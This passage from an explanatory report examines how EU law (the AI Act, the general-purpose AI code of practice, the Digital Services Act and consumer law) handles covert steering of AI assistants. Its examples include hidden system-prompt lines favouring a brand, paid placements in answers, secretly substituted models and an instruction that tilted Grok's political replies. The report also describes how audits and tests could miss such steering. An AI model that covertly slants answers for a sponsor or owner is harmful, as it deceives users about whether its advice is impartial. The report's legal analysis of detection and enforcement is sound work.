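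Suppliers must also mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply.

A customer cannot learn from either disclosure whether the advice is impartial. The shop's answers carry the same mark with or without the line about its own brand, and a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model can still mark that model's text correctly. A provider could add the mark and the slant in one step, because watermarking and covert steering can use the same technique. Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose the system prompt, the model version, the sources the system left out or the sponsors.

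### Harmful manipulation in the code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter meant for developers of the most capable models. Developers who sign it must always assess their models for the risk of harmful manipulation, along with risks involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

The code defines the risk as the strategic distortion of the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. It gives particular weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably detect. A signatory must estimate how capable its model is of such influence, decide what level of risk is acceptable, add safeguards and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

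This could produce good evidence of how persuasive a model is, but not of what its developer has told it to do. A developer could pass every persuasion test and still sell a sponsor a place in its answers, and a modest preference for one brand of appliance is probably too slight to count as strategic distortion under the code. The system prompt that signatories must include in their reports is more useful here, though only the regulator sees it.

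Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty. The European Union's omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Signing one does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Only harmonised standards can create that presumption, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

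The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for this designation is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), 28 services are now designated as very large online platforms or search engines.

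According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. They add that these are only some of ChatGPT's users, and that many questions will remain open until the Commission begins to supervise the service. One is whether the duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. If they don't, the duties could fail to cover a preference acquired in training whenever it shapes such an answer. An OpenAI model inside the appliance shop's app is a different service, so the designation does not cover it.

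The Act's rule on advertising labels (Article 26) and its ban on manipulative interface design apply to "online platforms", which store and publish material from their users. As worded, neither covers search engines, so OpenAI's duty to label ads in Europe comes mainly from consumer law.

Article 39 does apply, so OpenAI will have to publish a searchable repository of its ads that shows who paid for each one, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Each entry must stay available for a year after the ad last appears. A dishonest provider would omit from the repository any paid sentence inside an answer, but the dates of the listed ads would still be useful. Researchers could use them to compare what ChatGPT writes about hundreds of brands during and outside their campaigns, without buying any ads. Advertisers choose their own dates, so this comparison would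 be weaker than one with randomised campaigns.

Under Articles 34 and 35, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and reduce them. These include risks to fundamental rights, which under the Act include consumer protection. OpenAI must consider how its algorithms and ad-selection system contribute to these risks, so an adequate assessment should examine whether ads can influence answers. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, compared with a minimum of six months for high-risk logs.

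Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor gets access to relevant data and premises and can question staff. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor may not have sold OpenAI related non-audit services in the previous year. The audit checks whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act, which do not include keeping its promise that ads don't affect answers. A favourable report would support that promise only if the auditor had examined the model's inputs and training rewards. If the timetable for earlier designations also applies to OpenAI, it will receive its first audit report by about January 2028 and publish it within three months.

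Outside researchers can request unpublished data under Article 40 if they are independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so Ireland's regulator decides who qualifies. OpenAI can object on security or trade-secret grounds but must propose another way to provide the data. Researchers should ask which measurements OpenAI used to decide whether to release each new version. This would expose no one's conversations and would test whether advertising revenue influences training.

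### Hidden advertising in consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lists practices that are illegal in all circumstances. One is editorial content that promotes a product without making clear that a trader has paid for the promotion. Since 2022 the list has also included search results that do not clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. A higher sales commission can count as payment if the trader agreed to it in return for a higher ranking.

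A regulator applying the blacklist does not have to prove that anyone lost money, so it can act on the sale of a novel as well as a mortgage. If the bookshop's assistant searched the catalogue and promoted books because publishers had secretly paid for it, this would probably break the rule on search results. The rule fits less well when a model recommends a book from memory. An authority could then use the directive's general ban on hiding commercial intent, but it would have to show that the practice was likely to change the average consumer's decision. Experiments like the one with the books would help to show this.

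The case against the appliance shop is weaker. Nobody pays the shop to favour its own brand, and customers know that a shop wants to sell things. A human salesperson may recommend the house brand when two machines are closely matched. The line in the system prompt is therefore probably lawful, unless the shop advertises its assistant as impartial or the assistant misstates how quiet a machine is. A court might also find it unlawful if the assistant presented itself as a neutral adviser. No rule clearly requires the shop to tell customers about the line.

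Article 12 of the directive could be the most useful provision for testing OpenAI's promise. It allows courts and authorities to require a company to supply evidence for its factual claims, and to treat a claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. "Ads do not influence the answers" is a factual claim that helps promote the service. A European authority could arguably demand proof of it without first finding a slanted answer.

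### Powers and enforcement so far

The omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility under the AI Act for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT and Grok, while a national authority supervises the appliance shop. According to the preamble to the omnibus, assessment of ChatGPT starts with the risk assessment and audit under the Digital Services Act.

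The AI Office can demand documents, enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it and retain data. It can also appoint outside auditors. If a company resists, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. Retention orders are especially important for assistants, because a provider may otherwise delete the conversations that an investigator needs for comparison.

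According to the preamble, the authorities may use information obtained under one of the two Acts to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose AI Act inspectors found a contract selling places in ChatGPT's answers, but no significant harm. They couldn't give the contract to their colleagues who enforce the Digital Services Act without OpenAI's consent. Those colleagues would have to know what to ask for and use their own powers to obtain it.

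Regulators have apparently not yet issued a fine for manipulation under the AI Act. Enforcement has so far concerned more visible faults. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising repository and obstacles to researchers. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, prompted by sexualised images rather than hidden instructions. Italy's consumer authority closed a consumer-law case against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after the company promised clearer warnings about invented answers.

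### Objections and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus merely delayed the problem, with changes "more cosmetic than real". BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, attacked the original omnibus proposal as deregulation that mainly helps large technology companies.

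Both have a point. Detailed duties for a small company that sorts job applications may well cost more than they are worth. Yet the AI Act does not require a record of which instructions an assistant followed, even if it advises millions of people on what to buy. A short logging rule for all large assistants, covering prompt versions, model versions and paid placements, would cost little and do more against covert steering than most of the high-risk rules.

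The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law on manipulative design, personalisation and influencer marketing. It finished a public consultation in October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the new rules are unlikely to apply for several years.

Industry groups argue that the EU should enforce its existing rules before it adds more. They are largely right about paid influence, because hidden advertising is already illegal. BEUC wants companies to bear more of the burden of proof, which would help with hidden steering, where the company holds nearly all the evidence.

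### Covert practices that remain lawful or hard to detect

| Covert practice | Probable legal position | Main difficulty in proving it |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor pays for a slanted recommendation of a cheap product | Illegal hidden advertising, but outside the AI Act's ban | The contract and the instructions are private |
| A shop's assistant favours its own brand when two products are close | Lawful unless the shop claims to be impartial | Outsiders need hundreds of test questions |
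| An assistant steers a family into a much dearer mortgage | Illegal under the AI Act and consumer law | The AI Act may not require a log |
| An owner tilts a chatbot's political answers without payment | Usually lawful; very large services must assess the risk to public debate | A slant from training leaves no written instruction |
| A host secretly gives a shop a cheaper model | Usually a breach of contract; consumer law does not protect the shop | Tests miss rare or targeted substitution |
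| A model absorbs a brand preference from product reviews | Lawful unless it causes significant harm | It can look exactly like a paid preference |

The largest gap in the law itself is its weak coverage of political slant that nobody paid for. Consumer law concerns decisions about buying and using products, so it doesn't cover an instruction like the one that made Grok talk about South Africa. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to show that such answers changed people's decisions and caused significant harm, which is very hard when the strange replies lasted only a few hours. The Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks that Grok poses to elections and public debate, but not to tell users when somebody has changed Grok's instructions.
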